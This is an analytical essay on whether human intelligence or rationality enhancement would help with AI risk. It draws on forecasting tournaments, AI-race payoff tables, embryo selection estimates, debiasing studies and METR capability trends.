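| 1 in 2 | 1% | 99% |

A team that becomes much better at inventing designs, but no better at spotting its own errors, still faces a one-in-six chance of catastrophe when it goes ahead. Improving only its ability to spot errors reduces the risk more.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people a step or two smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might improve the checks, because they might notice when they were rationalising. They would still make mistakes, but they might stop being systematically overconfident, even in unfamiliar fields. Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to argue that this kind of thinking is possible, since he worked out general relativity from faint clues, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious.

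This hope conflicts with Muehlhauser's doubt that rationality keeps improving at very high IQs. Neither side has much evidence, and Muehlhauser's was largely anecdotal. The If Anyone Builds It supplement cites no study of very intelligent people's judgement, and Einstein is a single case whom we remember because he was right. He also spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that didn't work. Von Neumann argued for a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which would have killed millions of people, and the war it was meant to prevent never happened.

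The known correlations between intelligence and rationality give the optimists some support. If rationality kept rising with IQ in a straight line, people with an IQ of 190 would average 3 standard deviations above the mean for rationality (the top one in 740) if the correlation is 0.5, or 4.2 (the top one in 75,000) if it is 0.7. But the line would have to continue far beyond the range that psychologists have tested. Within that range, intelligence gave the least protection against favouring one's own convictions and failing to see one's own bias, which are the faults that Yudkowsky and Soares want to cure. Their hope therefore depends on something changing at the very top of the scale, and they don't explain what that would be.

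Researchers could test the effect of enhancement by asking enhanced people to predict the results of difficult experiments and counting how often they were right when they felt sure.

The history of cryptography suggests that even excellent checking can fail. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, notes that some codes with security proofs published by experts turned out years later to be insecure because a proof rested on a false assumption, even though the whole field had every incentive to find mistakes. Dai was criticising MIRI's old plan for a small team to build Friendly AI. He would be more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers examined a design over years or decades, within institutions designed to counteract their biases. On this view, much of what Yudkowsky and Soares hope to get from better brains would have to come from better institutions.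 Another participant replied that experts can sometimes know that a system is secure in a particular sense, even if many amateurs wrongly believe the same about their own systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their proposal requires AI development to stop first. They don't expect amplified researchers to win a race against AI companies over the next six years. The researchers would need years or decades without competition, so Yudkowsky and Soares would shut down the companies. They also want the researchers to be visibly altruistic from the start, to gain intelligence only slowly, and to work in a well-designed institution, since a group of geniuses might try to seize power. They call amplification the most promising of several options but say its success is very uncertain.

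Their argument is therefore compatible with most of Muehlhauser's. He feared what amplification would do during a race to build AI, and they agree that it wouldn't save the world if the race were still going on. But if people had halted AI development for decades, they would already have shown much of the good judgement that amplification is hoped to bring.

### Would smarter people see the danger?

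Amplification might help bring about the halt if it made more people understand why one was needed. Benson-Tilsen points out in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that most leaders of AI companies don't want everyone to die, and would stop if they understood that AGI would kill them. Someone who quickly grasps exponential growth can tell from the first thousand cases of a new disease how worried to be, and smarter researchers might similarly see where their own work was leading.

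Benson-Tilsen thinks there are limits to how far clever people can deceive themselves. People dismiss a danger more easily when it is abstract and 20 years away than when it is close and concrete, and understanding can make an abstract danger concrete. A virus is invisible, but nobody who understands infection would let a nurse use a needle that had just been in an HIV patient's arm.

But people learned to fear that needle from settled science that any school can teach, while experts still disagree about AGI. Greater intelligence might resolve the disagreement, or it might give both sides better arguments.

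Benson-Tilsen also expects social pressure to work. An AI researcher can now dismiss warnings by telling himself that the critics don't understand the technology. That would be harder if there were many enhanced people, clearly smarter and better informed than he is, and nearly all of them said that AGI must not be built. If they were divided, dismissing the warnings would not be much harder than it is now.

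Dai is more pessimistic. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he pointed out that hardly any of the millions of people with IQs above 145 are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about it, but they no longer have that excuse. He concluded that strategic competence, meaning skill at seeing which problems matter most and acting in time, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. As evidence, he also cited how long it took anyone to write down some very obvious strategic arguments. If he is right, amplification would do little to increase the strategic competence that humanity most lacks, and could easily create more and harder strategic problems.

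Dai's observation is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of those people have presumably considered the danger and think it small, which may be a mistake but isn't neglect. And hardly anyone at any level of intelligence works on AI risk. Suppose 10,000 people do, and 2,000 of them have IQs above 145. About 7.5 million people in the world have IQs that high, so about one in 3,750 of them would be working on the problem, compared with about one in a million of everyone else. Almost all of the cleverest people would be ignoring AI risk, as Dai says, but they would be over 200 times as likely as others to work on it. Education and opportunity would account for some of that difference. Someone would have to make this comparison with real numbers to measure how closely strategic competence is tied to intelligence.

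Benson-Tilsen tentatively replies that strategic competence, like solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people and organising large groups, takes high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. Greater intelligence lets people with those traits achieve much more. It is a poor substitute for the traits themselves, and works as one only for people who have also learned the right ideas.

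Suppose one person in a thousand has the missing traits, whatever their IQ. Of 7.5 million people with IQs above 145, 7,500 would be both brilliant and strategically competent. If amplification multiplied the number of people above 145 by a hundred, that group would grow to 750,000, which Benson-Tilsen could fairly call a great improvement. But there would also be nearly 750 million brilliant people without the traits, and the proportion would be no better than before. The improvement is worth having if a few people with good judgement can guide everyone else, but the people without the traits matter more if one reckless team can ruin things for everybody.

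A commenter on *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, who was partly playing devil's advocate, doubted that a few thousand new geniuses would get to guide anyone. The commenter argued that millions of people are already cleverer than Donald Trump or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but don't run the United States or OpenAI, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence and that new geniuses wouldn't change. The commenter expected more geniuses to speed up all research equally.

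Benson-Tilsen's general answer to such objections is that if society steers clever people into dangerous work or keeps them out of power, changing that is a hard problem, and hard problems need brainpower. Benson-Tilsen even doubts the sincerity of critics who think society turns intelligence to bad ends but don't spend their time finding out why. That seems unfair, since critics who can't fix the problem may still have good reason to oppose increasing intelligence. The general answer also assumes that hard problems go unsolved for lack of brainpower, which Dai disputes. People can also fail to solve them because they lack patience, courage or trust.

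Dai himself once advocated enhancement. In 2004 he urged MIRI, then under another name, to explore intelligence amplification as an alternative to building Friendly AI. He later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of von Neumann's ability, and trying to delay all significant work on AI until they grew up. He now says that the past decade should make people less hopeful about amplification, and that his view of it depends mostly on how it would affect strategic competence. He considers better strategic thinking a safer goal, though he sees no obvious way to achieve it. He still wants to pause or slow the development of AI while people work out what to do.

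## Does the effect on AI depend on which trait is improved?

Dai judges amplification by its effect on strategic competence, and Muehlhauser judged it by its effect on rationality and philosophical skill. Neither would expect a pill that raised only IQ to have the same effect as one that raised only rationality. The two pills could have opposite effects on the race between AGI and AI safety if capabilities research and safety research depend on the two traits to different degrees.

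### Four cases

In the illustrative race, AGI is 20 years away and safety is 30, so safety comes first only if enhancement multiplies the speed of safety research by more than 1.5 times as much as it multiplies the speed of capabilities research. Let *I* and *R* be researchers' intelligence and rationality, as multiples of today's levels. Suppose capabilities research runs at *I*^0.9 × *R*^0.1 times its present speed, and safety research at *I*^0.5 × *R*^0.5 times.

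Nobody has measured these exponents. They illustrate Muehlhauser's suspicion that building AGI mostly takes cleverness, while making it safe also takes good judgement. "Doubling" intelligence means improving it enough to double the speed of work that depends on intelligence alone. It doesn't mean doubling an IQ score, since IQ scores only rank people.

| Traits doubled | Capabilities speed (*a*) | Safety speed (*b*) | *b*/*a* | AGI arrives after | Safety arrives after |
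|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 20 years | 30 years |
| Intelligence only | 1.87 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 10.7 years | 21.2 years |
| Rationality only | 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 18.7 years | 21.2 years |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 10 years | 15 years |

Safety arrives too late in all four cases. Doubling intelligence alone brings AGI nine years closer and slightly widens the gap between AGI and safety. Doubling rationality alone barely speeds up AGI and cuts that dangerous gap from ten years to about two and a half. Doubling both keeps the ratio between the two timelines the same but shrinks the gap to five years, which would help if governments could delay AGI that long.

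With these exponents, *b*/*a* equals (*R*/*I*)^0.4, so it depends only on how much rationality grows relative to intelligence. For *b*/*a* to reach 1.5, rationality's growth factor would have to be about 2.8 times that of intelligence. Dawson's evidence that a higher IQ improves forecasts reduces the worry but does not remove it. If doubling intelligence also raised rationality by 41 percent, *b*/*a* would be 0.87 instead of 0.76, which is still worse than doing nothing.

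The result disappears if both fields have the same exponents. If each depends on intelligence with an exponent of 0.7 and on rationality with one of 0.3, any improvement speeds them up equally, and the choice of trait affects only how fast they both advance. If the original exponents were reversed, doubling intelligence would give the ratio of 1.32. Safety researchers now do much of the same experimental work as capabilities researchers, which has probably brought the exponents closer together since Muehlhauser wrote.

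### Moving people between fields

Changing what people work on can have a larger effect than changing their abilities. Suppose 100 people work on capabilities and 10 on safety, and each field's speed is proportional to its number of researchers. If 10 people move from capabilities to safety, capabilities research slows to 0.9 times its former speed and safety research doubles, so *b*/*a* is 2.2. AGI then arrives after about 22 years and safety after 15. Moving five people would also be enough for safety to arrive before AGI.

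The real gain would be smaller, since doubling the number of researchers seldom doubles progress. If speed rises only with the square root of their number, moving 10 people gives a ratio of 1.49, just short of the target. Some of the people who move might also be poor at safety research, and their old employers might replace them. But safety is such a small field in this example that a few recruits would still make a large difference.

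Rationality might therefore affect the outcome more by changing what people work on than by making them better at it. Doubling everyone's rationality gives a ratio of 1.32. If it also persuaded two of the 100 capabilities researchers to switch to safety, the ratio would be about 1.6 and safety would come first. Whether it would persuade any researchers depends on what they want and how dangerous they think AI is.

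### Why rational developers might race

Instrumental rationality helps people achieve their goals, whatever those are. Bostrom (2012) similarly argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial mind with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. Human goals probably vary less, but a very rational person can still care mainly about money or winning.

Imagine two AI companies that care only about profit. A safe AGI would bring them a total of 100 units, and a catastrophe would leave them with nothing. If both hold back, the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent and they split the profit. If one races, the risk is 20 percent and the racer takes 90 units. If both race, the risk is 40 percent and they split the profit. The table gives expected profits, with Alpha's listed first.

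| | Beta holds back | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha holds back** | 47.5, 47.5 | 8, 72 |
| **Alpha races** | 72, 8 | 30, 30 |

Alpha earns more by racing whether Beta holds back (72 against 47.5) or races (30 against 8). Beta is in the same position, so both race and earn 30, though each would earn 47.5 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has made a mistake, so a pill that improved their reasoning would only help them reach the same decision faster.

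Patient companies could keep the truce if they faced this choice every year and each threatened to race for ever after the other's first breach. A company that broke the truce would gain 24.5 once and lose 17.5 in every later year, so keeping the truce would be the better choice as long as each round had at least a 58 percent chance of being followed by another. Sandberg observes that intelligence goes with cooperation and long-term thinking, which is relevant to games of this kind. But the race to AGI may have only one round, because the winner might never have to deal with its rival again.

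### Von Neumann and preventive war

John von Neumann, whose abilities Dai once hoped to reproduce in many more people, was a founder of game theory. He is also the standard example of a genius who argued for something catastrophic, a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

*Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair 1957), an obituary of von Neumann in Life magazine, reports that after the Second World War he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had its own. It quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

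The obituary names no witness or document for this remark, and it appeared seven years later, when von Neumann could no longer correct it. Blair wrote admiringly of him, so he had no obvious motive to make him look bad. But people retelling such a remark can leave out its conditions. The philosopher Bertrand Russell is often listed as another advocate of preventive war, but according to *Russell and Preventive War*, many who describe him that way missed that his position was conditional. He later said he had been prepared to go to war if the Soviets did not give in to a threat.

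According to Blair, von Neumann reached his view by reasoning about world government rather than through game theory. He believed the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, so world government was inevitable. It could not come about while Soviet Communism controlled half the globe, so he thought conflict with the Russians was only a matter of time. Others argued that delay would make the war worse. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case that America's effective lead in atomic weapons would never be greater, because a couple of hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to destroy America's industrial centres.

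The argument holds if its premises are true. Suppose a war in 1950 would have killed 20 million people and a later one 100 million. Attacking at once would save lives on average if the chance of a later war was above 20 percent, and someone who thought that war was certain would want to attack immediately. The weak point is von Neumann's premise that war was certain. It has not happened in more than 75 years, which counts against the premise, though war may have been likely and we may have been lucky.

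The United States seems to have held back from preventive war mainly on moral grounds, not because it calculated better. *Historical Trends on Preemption* considers several explanations and finds that the most important was probably a strong moral aversion to starting a war. Gentile's account of postwar military planning similarly describes the idea of preventive war as widespread but at odds with an American ideal of never striking first, so leaders who advocated it were often cryptic.

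One man's opinion is weak evidence about clever people in general, and Blair notes that few other scientists advocated preventive war. But von Neumann's case does show that a highly intelligent person can reason logically from a premise they hold too confidently, and that a moral rule can protect people from the consequences.

### What good forecasters believe about AI

People who judged evidence better might see the danger and leave capabilities research, or they might conclude that the danger is small. The closest we have to a test is the evidence from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions.

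From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on various threats, worked in teams and could win prizes for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 2.13 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI experts.

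A pill that made AI researchers more like the superforecasters might send some safety researchers back to capabilities work. That would do little harm if the superforecasters were right about the danger from AI. But if the experts were right, the kind of judgement that makes someone a superforecaster is a poor guide to that danger, and the pill could make things worse.

The experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), about 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor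 of about a million, though an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 tournament questions that the institute could score by September 2025. It reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

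This doesn't show that the experts understand AI risk better. They also overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did, so they may expect fast progress in everything. And participants' accuracy on the 38 questions didn't correlate with their estimates of existential risk.

Errors about speed do affect the superforecasters' estimates of risk. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. Superforecasters later raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did over nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming AGI arrives this century, their median date for its arrival is now 2047, three years earlier than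 the experts'.

Four months of argument during the tournament changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this makes sense if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when the prospect of embarrassing feedback was remote. This resembles myside bias, and it affected both people chosen for their judgement and people chosen for their knowledge.

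A smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 ruled out some simpler explanations for the disagreement. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. After eight weeks, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, and von Neumann's case for war is one reason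 to sympathise with them.

People who give low estimates of the risk can still treat it as a priority. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide 100 new researchers among the threats to humanity, and both superforecasters and experts assigned the largest share to AI. A 0.38 percent chance of extinction equals about 30 million expected deaths in today's population, before counting future generations. More rational people who cared about those deaths might therefore move towards safety research without becoming pessimists.

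### More capable but not wiser

Muehlhauser's worry is a special case of an argument in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Amplifying IQ makes people more capable but, to the extent that wisdom is independent of IQ, no wiser. Competent people who pursue technology unwisely already endanger humanity, so adding competence alone increases the danger. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old with an adult's strength.

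The analogy exaggerates the imbalance. A small child has hardly any self-control, but people who took the pill would have as much as ordinary adults. Some people are already much cleverer than they are sensible. If IQ and rationality correlate at 0.5, about one in 24 people with an IQ of 145 is less rational than average, and most of them presumably do no great harm. The danger would come from having far more of them, particularly in a field where one team's mistake could affect everyone.

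In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen answers that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks. Even good values depend on understanding, and often on work by unusually insightful people. Persuading a whole society to adopt better values is also hard. Benson-Tilsen sees no clear limit to how much better people could become at these tasks, and thinks they may have to become much better before the risk falls substantially.

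This argument is convincing about working out what would be wise, but less convincing about acting on it. Acting is the child's main difficulty, since a three-year-old may know that hitting is wrong and still hit. *HIA and X-risk part 2* itself lists obstacles to better values that more ideas would not remove. People need time to turn the values they profess into action, and they have to decide what they care about. Persuading an AI researcher to stop also takes a kind of empathy that depends partly on traits unrelated to IQ.

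In Gizmodo's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?*, the philosopher Mark Walker worries that people with enhanced intelligence might become pig-headed or supremely self-confident. He thinks enhancement might work if it also increased self-reflection, modesty and control over biases. In the illustrative race, raising both traits equally only keeps the two fields advancing at the same pace. To do more than that, Walker's combination would also have to change what people choose to work on.

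### Rationality, altruism or coordination?

The payoff table can be used to separate three things that people might mean when they call for more wisdom. The companies in it lose only their profits in a catastrophe. Suppose instead that they care about the people who would die, including themselves, and count a catastrophe as a loss of 200. If both hold back, each expects 37.5, while a company that raced when its rival held back would expect only 32. If its rival races, a company expects −32 from holding back and −50 from racing. Each company does best by holding back whatever its rival does, so they don't need an agreement.

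Companies that care about the victims may still race if they underestimate the danger. If they believe that every risk is a tenth of its true size, racing looks better to them, by 84.2 to 48.75 if the rival holds back and by 40 to 5.8 if it races. These companies lack epistemic rationality, and correcting their estimates would end the race. The profit-seeking companies in the original table knew the exact risks and raced anyway because they lacked altruism, which moral enhancement is meant to supply.

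Coordination can make up for both failings. In the original table, a fine of 25 for racing would make restraint the better choice. A fine of 39 would deter even selfish companies that underestimated the risk tenfold. But somebody has to set the fine, detect racing and apply the rule to every company, including those in other countries. Voters and officials would need the foresight that the companies lacked, and much of what Dai calls strategic competence.

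Trust can matter as much as penalties. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares long-term thinking to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Unlike the companies in the payoff table, neither hunter gains by abandoning a cooperative partner, so even selfish hunters will go after the stag if each expects the other to. Benson-Tilsen argues that fraud and injustice weaken this expectation. People who have little hope for the future may then find the thrill and money of AGI research harder to resist. Higher intelligence alone would not give people a reason to trust one another.

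Governments might impose restraint before anyone is enhanced. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because the company had already released them. Some forecasters expected governments to act later because companies would voluntarily restrain themselves instead. In a one-round race like the one in the payoff table, companies will do so only if they care enough about a catastrophe and judge its likelihood correctly.

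## Which trait can be raised, and could it be done in time?

Restraint by companies or governments would provide more time. Whether enhancement could help in that time depends on which traits anyone knows how to raise, by how much, and how many years it would take.

### Schools, nutrition and drugs

Schooling is the best-established way to raise IQ. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five points. Some of the underlying studies compared pupils before and after a country raised its school-leaving age, so the gain isn't only due to clever people staying at school longer. Researchers still dispute how much of the gain is in general ability and how much comes from practising the skills that tests use.

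Other measures prevent losses in IQ. A participant in *SRG 4* estimated that iodine programmes raise IQ by three or four points on average. Another estimated that falling lead levels added perhaps five points to American teenagers' IQs between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, and almost nothing afterwards, because there was little lead left to remove. According to a commenter on *New cause area*, the charity Lead Exposure Elimination Project can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen called this fantastic if true, but noted that lead can be removed only once. Such programmes help millions of people reach the level they would have reached without iodine deficiency or lead exposure, but add few people at the very top.

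Drugs do less. Muehlhauser had found several that might increase mental capacity, but in 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found that a dose of modafinil improved test performance by about 0.12 standard deviations, and a dose of methylphenidate by about 0.21. On the IQ scale that would be two or three points, and the effect ends when the drug wears off. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls nootropics (drugs and supplements meant to sharpen thinking), brain training and good sleep "weaksauce".

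### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use IVF often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can take a few cells from each, and a company can then calculate a polygenic score for IQ, like the ones Dawson used to study forecasts. The parents pick the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking at random, is

gain = *i* × 15 × √(*R*²/2).

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts among unrelated people. The formula halves it because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. *i* is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo in a batch exceeds the average: 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

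| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score predicts 5% of variation | Gain if it predicts 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 9.2 points |

Choosing among a hundred embryos instead of ten adds only slightly more than using the better polygenic score instead of the poorer one. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because polygenic scores partly reflect family background, which embryos of the same parents share, and because the chosen embryo may fail to implant. Most couples get a handful of usable embryos from an IVF cycle, so getting a hundred would take many cycles or a way of making eggs in the laboratory.

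Companies already sell this. In 2024 The Guardian reported that staff of one start-up, Heliospect, had told prospective clients to expect a gain of more than six IQ points. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics openly offered IQ predictions for embryos for about $6,000, and Herasight did so for up to $50,000. The geneticist Shai Carmi, who has studied the method independently, told The Wall Street Journal that year that current scores explain 5 to 10 percent of the differences in IQ between people and that parents might gain three or four points. His estimate agrees with the table and is about the same as the gain from a year of school.

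Selecting for one trait can shift others. A commenter on *New cause area* worried that genes for intelligence also make people less sociable and more prone to mental illness. Benson-Tilsen replied that IQ correlates slightly positively with autism (about 0.2) but tends to correlate negatively with other clinical conditions, and that parents could select against those risks at the same time.

### Small shifts and rare people

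A gain too small to notice in one child can still increase the number of exceptional people. The table assumes that scores rise by the same amount for everyone, or for a random 1 percent of people, and that the spread of scores stays the same.

| Gain | People above 145, if everyone gains | People above 160, if everyone gains | People above 160, if 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2.3 times as many | 3 times | 1.02 times |
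| 15 points | 17 times | 43 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 points | 470 times | 8,000 times | 81 times |

If everyone gained 15 IQ points, there would be 43 times as many people above 160. If only 1 percent of people did, there would be 1.4 times as many. Embryo selection as companies sell it today would barely change the number, because it adds four points and is used in at most a small share of births.

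The people who use a method may not be a random sample, though. If the 1 percent who use it would have averaged 115 anyway because their parents are highly educated, adding 15 points to their scores would make people above 160 nearly eight times as common. A method that added 50 points would greatly increase the number of people at the top of the scale even if only 1 percent used it, which is why Benson-Tilsen wants large gains and has little interest in small ones.

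### The stronger proposals

Benson-Tilsen's overview rates germline engineering as the method that will work. This means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high IQ. It could be done by editing stem cells, choosing the best chromosomes from several cells, or repeating rounds of selection in a dish, which House and Muehlhauser called iterated embryo selection. According to the overview, simulations suggest that repeated selection could move the polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations. Existing scores explain over 12 percent of the variation in IQ, a correlation of at least a third, so a shift of ten standard deviations in the score should raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

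That falls well short of the overview's target, an IQ of 205. Children of average parents would have a mean IQ of 150, and only about one in 20,000 would reach 205, through luck in everything the genetic score doesn't capture. Exceptional parents or better genetic scores would raise the share. The calculation also assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up, even in combinations that no living person has.

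According to the overview, the biggest technical obstacle is epigenetic. A cell carries chemical marks that determine which genes are active, and an egg, sperm or embryo needs the right marks to develop into a healthy child. Biologists don't fully understand what those marks should be, or how to put them on a cell that has spent months in a dish.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but each method has its own problem. Editing genes in an adult brain means delivering the editor to enormous numbers of cells without damaging their DNA, and many of the relevant genes will already have had their effect. The overview gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic upper limit on the gain. Linking distant brain areas with electrodes would probably take more than a million connections, while present implants provide fewer than 10,000 and kill more neurons than they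 record from. Transplanting neurons would require complex surgery, and nobody can yet grow good ones. Copying a brain into a computer might succeed, but the overview describes it as extremely dangerous because even a partial success could be a large step towards AGI.

In the 2026 essay *FAQ*, which asks whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic methods to help, Benson-Tilsen doubts that any adult method would be faster. Geneticists can already learn from the natural variation among billions of people. To test an adult treatment, a researcher would have to treat a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for new ways of thinking to develop, all for one data point. Animal tests can show whether the treatment is safe, but not whether it makes anyone better at philosophy. Benson-Tilsen would consider switching to adult methods if a government funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and admits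 that this pessimism could easily be wrong.

### Training people to reason better

Nobody has found a drug that raises rationality or a way to score embryos for it. Training has a better record with rationality than with IQ, at least in reducing particular errors. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues had some people play a computer game that led them to commit certain biases, showed them how they had done so and let them practise avoiding them. Others watched an instructional video. The game reduced bias by about a third or more immediately and by about a quarter or more at least two months later; the video reduced it by about a fifth. One of the six biases studied was people's failure to see their own biases, which West and colleagues found was no smaller in their more sophisticated participants.

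People trained to avoid bias must still apply the training when nobody has mentioned bias. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this in 2019 with 290 graduate students who solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students didn't know that the case was connected to their training. Those who happened to be scheduled for the training before the case were less likely to choose the bad option that confirmed what they already believed. This is encouraging, since the error resembles approving a flawed AI design, but the study used only one case, at a business school. Johan Korteling and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found only 12 adequate studies that had followed people for at least two weeks, and just one that had tested whether the benefit carried over to different tasks.

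The clearest measurements come from forecasting. In a tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015, researchers gave randomly chosen participants less than an hour of training in techniques such as starting from how often similar events happen. Over the following year, those participants were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones, and the result held in each of the four years. That is very little training for a gain of that size. In Dawson's study, 15 points of IQ reduced errors about life expectancy by 10 to 20 percent, though the measures differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

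Muehlhauser hoped the Center for Applied Rationality would find out how much training can improve rationality, but it has left that question largely unanswered. It surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later, and they reported being more satisfied with their lives. The survey had no control group, people who pay for a workshop want it to have worked, and life satisfaction is not a measure of rationality.

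### AI as a reasoning aid

AI assistants may improve judgement more than any course does. In a trial published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people forecast real events. Those who could consult a strong language model were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no forecasts. One of the strong assistants helped even though the researchers had prompted it to be overconfident and ignore base rates, so participants may have gained mainly from the information it provided. One of the six questions strongly affected the average.

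In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed their own evidence with an AI model. Their belief fell by about 20 percent and was still lower two months later. This is notable because intelligence seems to help least with strong convictions. But the AI had been told to argue for the truth, and the same skill would help someone who told it to argue for a falsehood.

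An AI assistant doesn't change its user's own abilities. A surgeon who doesn't want to hear about a friend's bad accounts won't ask it to check them, and in Stanovich's terms that decision still depends on the surgeon's reflective mind. One participant in *SRG 4* hoped in 2014 that teams of people with ever better AI could keep AI development under control; another answered that most of the intelligence in such a team would come from the AI. But people can use assistants without waiting for a new generation to grow up, and a company could require that an assistant criticise every safety case its researchers write.

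### Why IQ is likelier to rise

On present evidence, rationality is the easier trait to improve a little in adults, and IQ is the only one anyone has a plan to improve enormously. The difference comes from how easily each trait can be measured. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), Benson-Tilsen writes that IQ is much easier to measure than other qualities and "therefore much easier to increase".

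A polygenic score is easier to build for intelligence than for rationality. Geneticists need DNA and a test result from hundreds of thousands of people, since each variant has a tiny effect. One of the main studies of intelligence used 269,867 people. Short tests of reasoning or memory are good enough. Stanovich's rationality test takes up to three hours, so giving it to as many people could take about 800,000 hours, and psychologists don't agree that it measures one trait. Parents also know what IQ points are, so a company can advertise a gain of six, but it couldn't advertise a gain of a third of a standard deviation in intellectual humility.

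A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought the strongest argument against amplification was that the first widely available methods would aim to raise IQ scores, producing people with exceptional technical ability but ordinary wisdom. The commenter wanted a "WQ test" for wisdom, and thought wisdom was easier to teach than other mental abilities but harder to raise with drugs or genes. Benson-Tilsen plans to make amplification so common that some of the people who receive it will also happen to be wise.

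Even IQ becomes a less reliable measure of intelligence once people try to raise it. Scores rise with practice, and a treatment could raise them just by improving mood or alertness. Benson-Tilsen would like someone to develop tests that detect a real increase in intelligence.

AI developers face the same asymmetry. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for attempts that succeed, has driven fast progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

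### How fast AI is moving

METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks, and that the best public models have reached 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to four or five months of progress at the current pace.

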